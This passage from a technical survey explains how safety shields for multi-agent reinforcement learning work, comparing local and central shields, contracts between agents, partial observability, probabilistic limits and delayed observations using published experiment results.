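The algorithm uses an abstraction function that maps each state to a label, such as the relative position of two robots. Every agent must be able to work out the current label by itself, but agents don't need to see the complete state and may otherwise see different things. Melcer, Amato and Tripakis later address agents without a shared label in *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (2024).

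The safety proof also assumes that every joint action is available in every state. Otherwise, two states with the same label might each have only one joint action available, a different one in each state, and the shields could not determine which to allow.

A shared label may still be insufficient if the shield has memory. Suppose two agents each control a valve, and the shield records how long each valve has been open. Both agents can measure the flow through each valve, but neither can see whether the other's valve is open. Sometimes no water flows through an open valve by chance. If agent 1 may either open or close its valve and no water flows through it, agent 2 cannot tell which action agent 1 took, so it cannot update its copy of the shield.

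Step 3 of the algorithm prevents this by requiring any two permitted joint actions to lead either to the same shield state or to states with no possible label in common. Each agent can then tell from the next label which state the shield has reached. In the valve example, the algorithm might therefore let agent 1 close its valve but not open it, even if both actions are safe. The condition always holds if each label belongs to only one shield state.

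### Local shields compared with central ones

Melcer and colleagues tested their algorithm on the four grid maps that ElSayed-Aly and colleagues had used for central shields, again with two robots. The label was the robots' relative position, so one shield worked on all four maps. Of the 25 joint actions, the central shield allowed an average of 23.30 per shield state, and the local shields allowed 22.07. These averages include states in which the robots are far apart. When they are close together, the local shields are more restrictive and let at most one robot move into a contested area.

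In another task, two particles had to move past each other without colliding or getting more than ten cells apart in either direction. The particles had momentum, so a shield had to intervene early. The central shield allowed 21.67 joint actions on average, and the local shields allowed 20.81.

The table shows the rewards with random starting positions. The last column gives the average number of violations in 100 test episodes without a shield; there were none with either kind of shield.

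| Task | Reward, central shield | Reward, local shields | Reward, no shield | Violations, no shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 78.6 | 76.1 | 83.6 | 2.0 |
| MIT | 82.6 | 83.2 | 81.4 | 0.4 |
| Pentagon | 88.4 | 80.3 | 89.1 | 0.9 |
| SUNY | 78.1 | 73.1 | 77.3 | 0.4 |
| Momentum, learners see positions and speeds | 94.6 | 94.6 | 93.7 | 2.8 |
| Momentum, learners see only positions | 70.8 | 80.5 | 33.2 | 115.7 |

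Melcer and colleagues conclude that agents with local shields perform about as well as agents with a central one. This is fair overall, but agents with local shields scored noticeably lower on Pentagon and SUNY, by more than twice the larger standard error. With fixed starting positions on SUNY, however, they scored 3.3 points higher than agents with a central shield.

The last row shows how useful a shield's memory can be. The learners saw only the current positions, not the speeds, but the shields could infer the speeds from how the positions changed. The paper doesn't explain why the learners earned more with local shields than with a central one. Having fewer actions to choose from may have made coordination easier to learn.

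In a project poster, Melcer (2024) reports thousands of collisions between agents training without a shield, and none with local shields.

Synthesising the shield for the grid maps took about five minutes, and splitting it took less than 30 seconds. The splitting time grows linearly with the number of pairs of a shield state and a label. But the method needs a central shield to start from, and ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not build one for more than two agents on these maps.

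### Promises that last

An algorithm that splits a central shield assigns right of way without considering the reward. Adalat and colleagues instead let agents make promises to each other and select the promises that lead to the highest team reward.

In Pressure Plate, one of their test environments, each of two doors stays open only while an agent stands on its plate. Two agents, the holders, stand on the plates while a third, the runner, crosses to the goal. The safety property requires that, until the runner reaches the goal, it can always go back through any door it has entered.

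If the runner's mask has to be safe against every action the holders could take, the runner can never enter a door, because a holder might step off its plate and trap the runner. If both holders promise to stay on their plates until the runner reaches the goal, the runner can cross safely.

Such a promise is a local obligation φᵢ, a safety formula in temporal logic over the variables assigned to agent i. A contract is a tuple of these obligations, one per agent. In Pressure Plate, each holder's obligation is to stay on its plate, and the runner's obligation is the global safety property.

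Before the agents start learning, an algorithm certifies the contract in the following steps:

1. It checks that the obligations φ₁, …, φₙ together imply the global property Φ.
2. It translates each obligation into a monitor, a finite automaton that enters a bad state as soon as no continuation can satisfy the obligation.
3. It combines the monitors with a model of the environment. Each state of the resulting game has the form x = (s, q₁, …, qₙ), where s is the environment's state and qᵢ is the state of agent i's monitor.
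4. It computes the winning region for rectangles, as described below.
5. It certifies the contract if the winning region contains every possible starting state.

For step 4, let W be a set of game states. The algorithm keeps x if no monitor is in a bad state and the agents have a rectangle that cannot lead out of W:

T(W) = { x : no qᵢ is bad, and some rectangle R satisfies Post(x, a) ⊆ W for every a ∈ R }.

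Post(x, a) is the set of states that can follow x when the agents take the joint action a. The algorithm starts with the set of all game states and applies T repeatedly until it reaches the greatest fixed point, as in an ordinary safety game.

Requiring a rectangle does not make the winning region smaller. A single joint action is already a rectangle, so x remains exactly when at least one joint action keeps the play in W. A central shield for the same obligations would have the same winning region and would differ only in how many joint actions it permits there.

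In each winning state, the algorithm then selects one rectangle and gives each agent its side as a mask. Any rectangle that stays in the winning region is safe. Adalat and colleagues choose the one whose masks contain the most actions in total. They break ties by the largest number of joint actions, then by a fixed order. Yang and Yoshida's rule can give a different result. For example, masks with one and five actions contain six actions in total and permit five joint actions, while masks with two and three actions contain five in total and permit six joint actions. Adalat and colleagues would choose the first pair, and Yang and Yoshida the second.

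At the doorway, the two larger rectangles are the same size, so only the fixed order breaks the tie. The obligation "robot 2 always chooses 0" removes the tie. Robot 2's mask is then {0}, which leaves robot 1 free to enter and earn the higher reward.

### Why can the agents rely on each other?

In a contract, each agent may rely on the obligations of all the others, so the reliance is circular. In the earlier printer example, such reliance failed because both processes could ignore the grants without breaking their guarantees. Brorholt and colleagues prevent circular reliance by putting the agents in a fixed order and letting each rely only on earlier ones.

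Adalat and colleagues allow circles because their algorithm certifies all obligations together. They prove by induction on time steps that the play never leaves the winning region. The play starts there. If it is there at step t and every agent chooses from its mask, the joint action belongs to the selected rectangle, so every possible next state is also in the winning region. No monitor is in a bad state in that region, so no agent ever breaks its obligation, and the obligations together imply Φ.

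Each agent relies only on restrictions that the other agents' masks already enforce at the same step. The certificate contains no guarantees of the form "if the others behave, so do I". *Modular Control Plane Verification via Temporal Invariants* (2022) traces this kind of circular argument back to Misra and Chandy, who used induction over time in 1981 to prove that it can be sound.

### Can each agent work out its own mask?

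The proof assumes that every agent uses the correct mask at every step. Adalat and colleagues state this as a separate condition, which requires a function that maps the name of the active contract and agent i's past observations to agent i's mask. Agent i does not have to work out the other agents' masks.

If every agent sees the full state, the condition always holds. The environment's states determine how the monitors move, so each agent can run copies of all the monitors and look up its mask. If an agent sees less, the engineer has to check the condition separately, because the certification algorithm tests only the implication and the starting states. Adalat and colleagues give their learning agents extra information about the game state so the agents can recover their masks.

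### Choosing a contract during training

Before training, the algorithm tries many combinations of obligations and stores the certified ones in a library. During training, a bandit algorithm, which repeatedly chooses among options with uncertain rewards, selects one contract at a time. The agents train under that contract for five or ten episodes, and the algorithm records the average team reward.

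After trying every contract once, it selects the contract C with the highest value of

μ_C + β · √(log(1 + N) / N_C).

μ_C is the average reward under C, N_C counts how often the algorithm has used C, and N is the sum of these counts, or 1 if that sum is less than 1. The second term favours contracts with little recent data, and β determines how strongly. Old rewards become less informative as the agents learn, so the algorithm multiplies all old counts and rewards by 0.95 after each block of episodes. After 14 blocks, a result has about half its original weight.

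The algorithm changes contracts only between episodes. If it switched during an episode, the current state might lie outside the new contract's winning region. The agents also have to agree on the new contract, so they communicate briefly during training, but not while an episode is running.

Every contract in the library is safe, so a poor selection can lower the reward but cannot cause a violation. Adalat and colleagues do not prove that the bandit algorithm finds the best contract.

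### Tests in six environments

Adalat and colleagues compared 15 algorithmic variants: eight without shields, five with ordinary shields and two with contracts. They ran each setting three times for a million steps. The algorithms controlled small teams of two or three agents.

| Environment | Safety property | Contracts tried | Certified | Retained contracts stricter than the property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
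| Car Platoon | Cars keep a safe gap | 12,001 | 22 | 1 |
| Connector | Reserved routes stay clear | 4097 | 81 | 1 |
| Flatland | Trains never deadlock | 4097 | 337 | 2 |
| Level-Based Foraging | No attempt to collect food fails | 4097 | 390 | 1 |
| Pressure Plate | The runner can always get back | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| RWARE, a warehouse | Robots make way for loaded ones | 1369 | 16 | 0 |

In Car Platoon, Flatland and Level-Based Foraging, agents with contracts received higher rewards than agents with ordinary local shields. Their rewards approached those of a centrally controlled team with a central shield. Training took about as long with contracts as with ordinary shields, not counting the time needed to build the library.

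For the other three environments, Adalat and colleagues report that no factorised shield exists, meaning that no set of masks is safe against every action of the teammates. In Connector, an agent cannot stop its teammate from entering cells reserved for the agent's route. In RWARE, an unloaded robot has to leave the cell in front of a loaded one, but whether it can depends on what both robots do in the same step. In Pressure Plate, the experiments used a substitute shield that kept the runner out of the doors, so the agents could not complete the task.

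This result applies only to masks that follow the cautious rule. In all three environments, Adalat and colleagues found certified contracts, so central shields exist too. The algorithm by Melcer and colleagues could split such a shield among the agents if they all had access to a shared label. The comparison does not include shields split this way, so it shows that contracts do better than cautious masks, but does not show whether they do better than a fixed right of way.

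The table also suggests that the masks do not always depend on the agents' additional promises. In RWARE, none of the retained contracts requires more than the safety property, and the masks exist because the algorithm certifies them together instead of testing each one against arbitrary teammates. In Pressure Plate, the promises are essential, but only one contract passed certification, so the bandit algorithm had no alternatives to choose from.

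### The limits of the library

Adalat and colleagues prove that if some contract in the library permits an optimal safe policy, the best policy across the whole library is optimal. In principle, a contract could be so specific that each mask contains only the optimal action, but an engineer would need to know the optimal policy to write it. Without that knowledge, the search may miss every contract that permits the best behaviour.

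The search in the experiments covered only formulas with at most one level of operators above the variables, and it stopped after a fixed number of combinations. In Car Platoon, fewer than one in 500 of the contracts it tried passed certification. A larger search would take a lot of computation, because the algorithm has to solve a new game for each contract whose obligations imply the safety property. Each game contains the joint state of all agents and their monitors, so it grows exponentially with the number of agents, like the game for a central shield.

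*Contract-Based Distributed Synthesis in Two-Objective Parity Games* (2023) computes the contract directly, without a library. Its algorithm handles games between two players with separate objectives and finds a suitable contract whenever the players could achieve both objectives by cooperating.

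## Can agents be shielded if they neither communicate nor see the full state?

Agents that neither communicate nor see the full state can often be shielded, but the known methods sometimes fail to find a shield that exists. The local shields in the previous section used the full state, or at least a label that every agent could work out. Synthesizing a shield that uses only its own agent's observations means solving a much smaller game. However, the shield has to allow for everything the agent cannot see, and sometimes no action is safe in every case that fits the observations.

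In a line of cars, the full state contains every car's speed and every gap, but each driver observes only two speeds and one gap, so the game for one driver is much smaller. With 16 possible speeds and gaps of 1 to 199 metres, a single follower has about 51,000 combinations, while the full state has 162 million for three cars and about 5 × 10³² for ten.

### Projecting the game onto one agent's view

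Brorholt and colleagues build a separate game for each agent, in which the states are the agent's possible observations. In this projected game, action a can lead from observation o to observation o′ if it can do so in at least one full state that fits o, given some choice of actions by the other agents. This makes the other agents part of the environment, and the usual fixed-point computation produces the shield.

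An observation counts as safe only if every full state that fits it is safe. Suppose two robots share a narrow doorway, and each can detect only whether it is itself in the doorway. Robot 1's reading "inside" fits both a safe state, where robot 2 is outside, and an unsafe one, where both robots are inside. The reading counts as unsafe, so robot 1's shield keeps it out. If one safe state were enough, both shields would let their robots enter, and the robots could collide.

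If every agent has such a shield for its own part of the safety property, the shields together enforce the whole property. Every run of the real system appears in each agent's projected game, so any violation in the real system would also occur in some agent's game, and that agent's shield prevents it.

Often, however, some agent has no such shield. In Brorholt and colleagues' example, the cars are numbered from back to front, and the environment drives the front car. Every second, each of the other cars brakes by 2 m/s, accelerates by 2 m/s or keeps its speed, which can range from −10 to 20 m/s. Every gap must stay above 0 and below 200 metres. If two cars collide, both stop and no longer respond to their controllers.

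Car 2 has no safe action in its projected game, because car 1 may hit it from behind. Car 2 then stands still, and car 3 may reverse into it or drive out of range. A sensor that measured the gap behind car 2 would not help, because car 2 cannot make car 1 brake.

### Guarantees in a fixed order

In reality, car 1 has a shield too, so it will not hit car 2. Brorholt and colleagues build this into the synthesis by letting each agent rely on the guarantees of agents earlier in a fixed order:

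1. Car 1 has no car behind it. Its shield guarantees a safe gap to car 2 without relying on any other shield.
2. The model for car 2 leaves out every move that would break car 1's guarantee. Car 2's shield then guarantees a safe gap to car 3.
3. Car 3 relies on the guarantees of cars 1 and 2, and so on up the line.

Each car therefore relies on the car behind it and watches the car in front, as human drivers do.

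More generally, let φᵢ be the guarantee of agent i. The shield for agent i must enforce φᵢ in a model of the system from which the most permissive central shield for φ₁, …, φᵢ₋₁ has removed all unsafe joint actions. The actual shields of the earlier agents never allow more than this central shield does, so anything that can happen in the real system can also happen in the model. The shield for agent i therefore enforces φᵢ in the real system too.

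The fixed order rules out circular reliance without the game over the joint state that the contracts of Adalat and colleagues require.

The guarantees for the line of cars are the parts of the safety property, but in a second example, a chemical plant, the engineers had to add further guarantees. Ten production units pass liquid to each other and finally to two consumers. Each unit's controller reads a common clock and its own storage level, and can open or close three inlets. No tank may overflow, and units 9 and 10, which supply the consumers, must never run empty.

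Unit 9 cannot guarantee by itself that it won't run empty, because its outside supplier delivers less than the consumer may demand. The engineers therefore required that no unit run empty, although the original property covered only the last two. Units 1 to 3 rely on no other unit, units 4 and 5 rely on units 1 to 3, and so on towards the consumers. Brorholt and colleagues call finding such guarantees an art, and leave automating it to future work.

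Once the guarantees are in place, synthesis is fast.

| System | Central shield | Local shields |
|---|---|---|
| Three cars, gaps below 50 metres | 78 minutes | 3 seconds |
| Three cars, gaps below 200 metres | stopped after 12 hours, less than 3% complete | 6.5 seconds |
| Ten cars, gaps below 200 metres | not attempted | the same 6.5 seconds |
| Chemical plant, ten units | not attempted | less than 1 second |

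Adding followers to the line does not increase synthesis time, because they all have the same kind of observations and guarantees and can each use a copy of one shield. The plant needed two kinds of shield, one for units with one outgoing pipe and one for units with two. If every agent were different, each would need its own synthesis, but the total time would still grow only in proportion to the number of agents, as long as each agent's view stayed small.

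### Training one agent at a time

The guarantees also simplify learning. Brorholt and colleagues define agent i as depending on agent j if j's choices can affect what i observes. Their method, cascading learning, first trains an agent that depends on no other agent. It then fixes that agent's policy, treats it as part of the environment and trains an agent that depends only on those already trained.

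In the line of cars, the method first trains car 9, which follows the front car, and then works back along the line. This is the reverse of the order in which the cars rely on each other's guarantees, and it is possible only because of the shields. Car 9 already affects what car 8 observes. Without shields, car 8 could also affect what car 9 observes, by hitting it. Neither could then be trained first, and the method would stop with an error.

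Each agent trains under the conditions it will later face, because the policies it depends on are already final. If every agent finds its unique best policy, no change to the policies can help one agent without harming another. This is because the first agent in the training order whose policy changes depends only on agents whose policies stay the same, so its result gets worse.

The total can still be worse than necessary. If car 9 drove more smoothly, the eight cars behind it might be able to follow more closely. But car 9 learns only from its own gap, so it isn't rewarded for helping them.

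In the tests with ten cars, the cost was the sum of all gaps over 100 seconds. The table shows it as an average gap per car.

| Method | Cost | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 71,871 | 80 metres |
| Cascading learning with shields | 26,435 | 29 metres |
| Best policy trained with MAPPO, without shields | 16,854 | 19 metres |

A single shielded policy that chose all nine accelerations together did little better than random choices, probably because it had too many combinations to learn. MAPPO, a widely used deep-learning algorithm for teams, produced the lowest cost, but its best policy drove very close to the car in front, risking a crash. Many other MAPPO runs had costs above 100,000, mostly from penalties for violations. In the chemical plant, cascading learning did best, with a cost of 172, compared with 291 for MAPPO and 292 for central learning.

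The comparison does not separate the effect of the shields from that of the training method. Brorholt and colleagues trained MAPPO without the shields and with its default settings.

### Choosing masks for agents with different sensors

The ordered method works well if an engineer can say which agent should promise what. The 2024 method of Melcer and colleagues instead searches for a suitable division of responsibility. It starts from a central shield and works as follows:

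1. For each state, it lists all the safe action rectangles that cannot be enlarged.
2. It chooses one of these rectangles for each state, which gives every agent a mask for that state.
3. An agent may not be able to tell which of several states it is in. For each observation, its shield therefore allows only the actions that are in its mask for every state that fits the observation.
4. If some observation is left without any action, the choice of rectangles has failed.

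The shields are safe if every observation has at least one allowed action. In any true state, each agent then chooses an action from its mask for that state, so the joint action lies in a safe rectangle.

Choosing the rectangles is the difficult part. In an example from Melcer and colleagues, two agents each choose 0 or 1. They must choose the same number in state A and different numbers in state B. Agent 1 can tell the states apart, but agent 2 cannot. Every safe rectangle contains a single joint action, which leaves four possible choices.

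| Joint action in A | Joint action in B | Agent 2's action in A and B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | (0,1) | 0 and 1 | fails |
| (0,0) | (1,0) | 0 and 0 | works |
| (1,1) | (0,1) | 1 and 1 | works |
| (1,1) | (1,0) | 1 and 0 | fails |

The choice works if agent 2 always does the same thing and agent 1, which has the better sensor, adapts. An algorithm that picks rectangles arbitrarily may miss this choice. Trying every combination is impractical because 100 states with two rectangles each have 2¹⁰⁰ combinations.

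Melcer and colleagues therefore turn the choice into a Boolean formula and pass it to a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make such a formula true. One group of variables records which rectangle R the algorithm chooses for each state q. Another records whether agent i may take action a after observation o. The formula requires that:

- the algorithm chooses exactly one rectangle for each state;
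- if it chooses R for state q, agent i may not take an action outside its side of R after any observation that fits q;
- every agent has at least one allowed action after every observation.

If the solver finds suitable values, they directly describe the local shields.

### Adding a short memory

Sometimes no choice of rectangles works if the shields use only the current observation. Melcer and colleagues therefore let each shield use the last few observations as well. In the earlier task with momentum, one previous position is enough for agents that see only positions.

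A longer memory makes the formula much larger. The table shows this for a task on a 6×6 grid.

| Earlier observations | Boolean variables | Time to split the central shield |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15,106 | less than 0.1 seconds |
| 1 | 602,990 | 3 seconds |
| 2 | 25.8 million | 4 minutes 33 seconds |

These times don't include synthesising the central shield, which often takes much longer. The method removes the need for a common view of the state, but it still requires a central game small enough to solve.

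### Robots with flashlights

Melcer and colleagues tested the method with two agents. In one group of tasks, robots on the four familiar grid maps see each other only when they are at most two cells apart. Arbitrary rectangles are good enough here because robots more than two cells apart cannot collide in one step. All their actions are therefore safe, and the states they cannot tell apart all have the same masks.

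The other group of tasks is harder. Each robot sees only the adjacent cells and has to move at every step, so it cannot avoid danger by waiting. It can switch on a flashlight for one step to reveal the other robot up to five cells away, but the flashlight then has to recharge. Arbitrary rectangles failed in these tasks, while the SAT solver found shields.

The table gives the average rewards for random starting positions and the violations by unshielded agents in 100 test episodes. None of the shielded agents violated the safety property.

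| Grid | Steps to recharge | Local shields, no memory | Local shields, one earlier observation | Central shield | No shield | Violations without shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6×6 | 3 | 65.4 | 74.9 | 84.7 | 83.4 | 7.2 |
| 6×6 | 6 | −23.8 | 30.0 | 76.9 | 83.5 | 5.5 |
| 10×10 | 2 | −52.4 | 57.2 | 16.9 | 43.2 | 6.9 |
| 10×10 | 3 | −109.6 | 38.1 | 14.5 | 18.3 | 9.3 |
| 10×10 | 4 | −171.7 | −55.1 | 38.9 | 49.8 | 6.4 |

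Memory helps because a robot that has just seen the other one can move freely for a short time after the light goes out. When the flashlight takes longer to recharge, the robots go longer without this information, and the shields block more moves. On the small grid with a six-step recharge, remembering a second past observation raised the reward from 30.0 to 62.9.

On the large grid, the local shields with memory did better than the central shield for the two shorter recharge times. This difference reflects the learning more than the shields, because the central shield's results varied widely between the ten training runs. With four steps to recharge, the local shields did far worse than the central one, a case the paper reports only in its appendix.

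The main results for the robots that see two cells also come from a single map, ISR. Agents with local shields earned an average reward of 61.1 there with arbitrary rectangles and 45.0 with the SAT solver, compared with 61.8 with the central shield and 5.6 without a shield. On the other three maps, with random starting positions, the average reward was negative for every method, including the central shield. The agents had not learned these tasks, so these maps provide little evidence of how much the local shields reduce reward.

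*Shield Decentralization for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2024), a three-page account of the same approach, reports a reward of −0.6 for the first case in the table. The full paper reports 65.4 for that case with memoryless local shields. Both versions report no violations with shields, so the safety result is much more stable than the rewards.

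### Tracking the possible states of a global shield

A memory of only the last few observations leaves out anything that happened earlier. Yang and Yoshida instead have each local shield track the states a global shield could be in, given everything its agent has observed so far.

An engineer begins by writing a short program that describes safe behaviour. In this notation, Sh.P means that the next state must belong to the set Sh, after which the rest of the program, P, applies. A program can also repeat itself, or choose between two continuations depending on the current state. An algorithm then builds the shields in three steps:

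1. It turns the program into an automaton that records how far the program has run.
2. It builds a global shield, a Mealy machine that tracks the automaton's state and the set of states the environment could be in. For each situation, the global shield outputs the safe action rectangle with the most joint actions.
3. It builds a local shield for each agent. The local shield tracks every state of the global shield that fits the agent's observations, and allows only the actions that are in the agent's mask for all of them.

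Yang and Yoshida illustrate this with two robots that start from known positions but see nothing. The program lists three arrangements of the robots, one for each step, that lead both to their targets without a collision. Each local shield only has to count the steps. Their claim that no shield based on the current observation alone could work here is too strong, because the robots can wait, and a shield that always made both wait would prevent every collision. But the robots would then never reach their targets.

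The local shields track only an agent's observations, not its past actions. They may therefore fail to rule out states that those actions would exclude, and block more actions than necessary.

### What the robots gain from seeing further

Yang and Yoshida compared two programs on small grids. Both require every next state to be safe. The conservative program allows an action only if it is safe in every state the system could have reached. The less restrictive program has a separate branch for each combination of observations the agents could make, so an action has to be safe only in the states that fit that combination.

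The table shows results for two robots on 4×4 grids with nine obstacles and seven free cells. The robots chose at random from their available actions. A shield failure means that a local shield could not offer any action.

| Observation radius | Shield | Collision | Shield failure | Both robots arrived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | none | 0.727 | 0 | 0.273 |
| 2 | conservative | 0 | 0 | 0.051 |
| 2 | less restrictive | 0 | 0 | 0.929 |
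| 1 | conservative | 0 | 0 | 0.055 |
| 1 | less restrictive | 0 | 0 | 0.906 |
| 0 (blind) | conservative | 0 | 0 | 0.046 |
| 0 (blind) | less restrictive | 0 | 0.325 | 0.295 |

Both shields reduced the share of runs with a collision from 0.727 to 0. The conservative shield did this largely by keeping the robots in place, so they rarely arrived. With the less restrictive shield, robots that could see just one cell arrived in about nine runs out of ten.

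For blind robots, the less restrictive shield failed in about a third of the runs. The global shield selects a rectangle for each branch separately, but a blind robot cannot tell the branches apart. If its masks in two possible branches have no action in common, its local shield has no action it can allow. This is the same problem as in the example with states A and B. Yang and Yoshida suggest using the SAT method to choose better rectangles.

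A third robot makes failures more common. On the 4×4 grids, the less restrictive shield failed in 41.4% of runs at radius 1 and 2.2% at radius 2. All three robots arrived in 25.6% of runs at radius 1 and 53.3% at radius 2. There were still no collisions, although Yang and Yoshida count a collision only when robots end up in the same cell, not when they swap places.

In another test, two robots learned on 3×3 grids with an observation radius of 1. None of the shielded robots collided. Those with the less restrictive shield arrived most often. Training hardly helped those with the conservative shield, because that shield left them few moves.

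These grids are very small, and synthesis could be difficult for larger ones. Two robots in seven free cells have 42 joint positions, which form 2⁴² possible sets, or about 4.4 trillion. The global shield's states can contain any of these sets, and each local shield tracks sets of such states. Perhaps few of these sets occur in practice, but Yang and Yoshida don't report how long synthesis takes.

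### How can this work if the problem is undecidable?

Although the problem is undecidable, an algorithm can still solve some cases and stop without an answer on others. The methods in this section are designed to be sound, meaning that any shield they find prevents every violation in the model. They are also incomplete, so they may fail to find a shield when one exists.

Melcer and colleagues say that their algorithm must sometimes fail because the problem is undecidable. This is true if shields may have any amount of memory. But if a shield may use only a fixed number of observations, there are finitely many possible shields, and testing them all would always give the right answer. For two agents with ten observations and five actions each, this would take far too long, because there are 31²⁰ combinations of masks, or about 7 × 10²⁹.

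The algorithm can also fail for a simpler reason. Suppose a robot without sensors stands in a safe room between two ledges that collapse if it stays on them. From the left ledge it must step right, and from the right ledge it must step left. A central shield lets the robot step onto either ledge because the shield has access to the robot's position and can send it back. The algorithm therefore needs a mask that works in the room and on both ledges, and no such mask exists. A shield that always kept the robot in the room would be safe, but the algorithm misses it because it also requires a safe action in states that the robot would never reach under that shield.

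Remembering more observations does not always help a shield. Suppose two traffic lights without sensors must alternate, with exactly one green at every step. Each light needs to store only whether it was green at the last step. But its observations are always the same, so after the first few steps, a shield that remembers only the last ten observations cannot determine which light should be green. A program in the notation of Yang and Yoshida can describe the alternation, which the local shields can then track.

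If the ordered method fails, this shows only that the chosen guarantees and order did not work. For example, car 2 has no shield if it relies on no other car, but it has one if it can rely on car 1. An engineer can therefore try other guarantees, although there is no general procedure for deciding when to stop.

The methods also differ in when engineers discover a failure. With the ordered method and the SAT method, they learn before the agents start that there is no shield, and can add a sensor or change the design. A local shield by Yang and Yoshida may run out of actions while the agents are moving. Engineers can check for this in advance with PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, which calculates the highest and lowest probability of a failure or a collision over all the agents' possible policies. For the two blind robots with the three-step program, both probabilities were zero.

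## What does a shield's guarantee assume, and what happens when an assumption fails?

A shield's proof covers a model of the agents and their surroundings. It applies to real agents only if the model includes every event that can happen, observations are current and correct, messages arrive, every agent obeys its shield, and the specification describes the harm engineers want to prevent.

### Events missing from the model

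In the car game, the rear car can always lose one unit of speed per step. Suppose it drives at speed 2 with a gap of 2, and the front car stands still. The shield makes the rear car slow to 1, which is safe in the model. If the road is icy and the rear car stays at speed 2, it hits the front car in the same step.

An engineer can add ice to the model. But if braking can fail at every step, a moving car has no winning state, and the new shield never lets it drive. Limiting the number of failures is more practical. If braking can fail in one step at most, the worst case is a failure in the first step of braking, when the car still covers v cells. The car then needs a gap of

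g ≥ 1 + v(v − 1)/2 + v = 1 + v(v + 1)/2.

At speed 3, this is 7 cells instead of 4. Bloem and colleagues mention a similar, earlier idea by Ehlers and Topcu called k-resilience, in which a controller for a GR(1) specification tolerates bursts of up to k glitches.

Rounding can also make a model wrong. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) tested shields in the driving simulator CARLA, where cars move continuously. The finite model deliberately overestimated acceleration and underestimated braking. In tests with pedestrians, rounding errors still occasionally took the car into states where the shield had no action to allow, although the car never violated the specification.

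For states outside the winning region, Könighofer and colleagues recommend a fallback, such as braking, landing or taking the safest available action. A fallback does not restore the guarantee, because the environment can force a violation from any of these states. It helps only when the real environment is less adversarial than the modeled one.

### Accepting a small risk

When no shield exists under a worst-case model, as in the Pac-Man example, engineers can use probabilities instead. Yin and colleagues explain that the guarantee then changes from "every possible run satisfies the specification" to "a run satisfies it with probability at least 1 − ε".

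Könighofer and colleagues' probabilistic shields allow an action if the agent can afterwards keep the probability of reaching an unsafe state within h steps to at most ε. h is finite because a small risk that recurs forever will eventually lead to an unsafe state.

This limit applies to each action separately, so a whole run can exceed it. In an example from the same article, action A is harmless, action B leads to a bad state with probability 0.1, and the limit on the probability of reaching a bad state within four steps is 0.1. The shield allows B at every step because the agent could choose A from then on. An agent that chooses B at all four steps reaches a bad state with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 0.34.

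Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, prove a bound for whole runs. If the shield limits the risk of each action to λ, the probability of a violation within n steps is at most

1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ.

With λ = 0.1 and n = 4, this gives the same 0.34, so the bound cannot be lower in general. To keep the total risk over 1000 steps below 1%, an engineer would have to set λ to about 0.00001.

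The bound assumes that the agent never gets stuck in a state where the shield allows no action. Shields that look only a fixed number of steps ahead can lead an agent into such a state. Some earlier shields avoid this by comparing each action with the safest one available, so they always allow at least one action. But even the safest action may be very dangerous, so these shields don't bound the total risk.

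A shield could instead track the risks the agent has already taken and allow B only once. Könighofer and colleagues consider this approach hard to compute and conservative, because it blocks actions over dangers the agent has already survived.

Another experiment tested how the limit affects learning. A simulated drone had to deliver packages between buildings while wind pushed it off course with a probability of 5%. The shields looked 20 steps ahead and used limits of 0, 0.03 and 0.05. Lower limits led to fewer crashes. With a limit of 0, the drone learned a long route around the buildings. With either of the other limits, it learned faster and earned more reward than with a limit of 0 or no shield.

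Probabilistic logic shields make an action less likely the more probable it is that the action is unsafe, rather than using a fixed limit. *Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chatterji and Acar, 2025) studies them for several agents in decentralised environments.

### Learning a shield without a model

When nobody has a model or a specification, agents can learn their shields from their own violations, as in *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2025). For each agent i, a neural network gives every action a score Fᵢ between 0 and 1, and the agent's mask contains the actions that score above 0.5. The network divides all scores by the highest one, so the highest-scoring action always scores 1 and the mask is never empty.

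The masks also have to fit together. The method therefore combines the scores into a prediction for the joint action a in state s,

F(s, a) = max( D(s, a), minᵢ Fᵢ(s, aᵢ) ),

where D is another learned function. Training moves F towards 1 for joint actions that turned out to be safe and towards 0 for violations.

At the doorway, F must be close to 0 when both robots enter. The minimum must then be close to 0 too, so at least one robot, say robot 2, has a low score for "enter" and loses that action from its mask. Robot 2 could still safely enter alone, and F can predict this correctly because D can supply the high value. Without D, training on that safe joint action would push robot 2's score back up.

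This approach gives up safety during training, because the agents have to violate the property to learn it. It also gives no proof of safety afterwards, since the networks may be wrong about states the agents rarely visited. Violations still fell to zero per episode in tests with two agents, on a grid and in the cooking game Overcooked. Unshielded agents in Overcooked were still colliding late in training, and agents penalized for collisions never learned a useful policy. The shielded agents earned almost as much reward as the unshielded ones.

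The method requires full observability and at least one safe action in every state. The second requirement rules out many systems with momentum. Like the earlier monitor that checked only for immediate collisions, the method would allow speed 3 at (4,2). Melcer and colleagues suggest treating any move into a state without safe actions as a violation, but leave this to future work.

### Observations that arrive late

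Suppose the rear car receives each reading of the gap one step late. It drives at speed 2, the front car stands still, and the latest reading is 4. A shield that treats this reading as current lets the car hold its speed. But the gap has already shrunk to 2, so the cars collide.

A delay-resilient shield combines the old reading with the actions taken since. The front car may have advanced by up to three cells, so the gap could now be 2, 3, 4 or 5. The shield makes the rear car slow to 1, the only available speed that is safe at a gap of 2. If the gap is 5, the car has slowed unnecessarily.

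Cano Córdoba and colleagues compute shields for a worst-case delay of δ steps. The shield must store the last δ actions, and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with δ. Their algorithm therefore solves the game for no delay first, then for one step, and so on. A state that is losing with a short delay is also losing with a longer one, so the algorithm can remove it before the next round.

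In the CARLA experiments, each step lasted half a second. The table shows how long synthesis took.

| Delay | Two cars at an intersection | Car and pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 13 seconds | 9 seconds |
| 2 steps | 48 seconds | 34 seconds |
| 3 steps | 167 seconds | 119 seconds |

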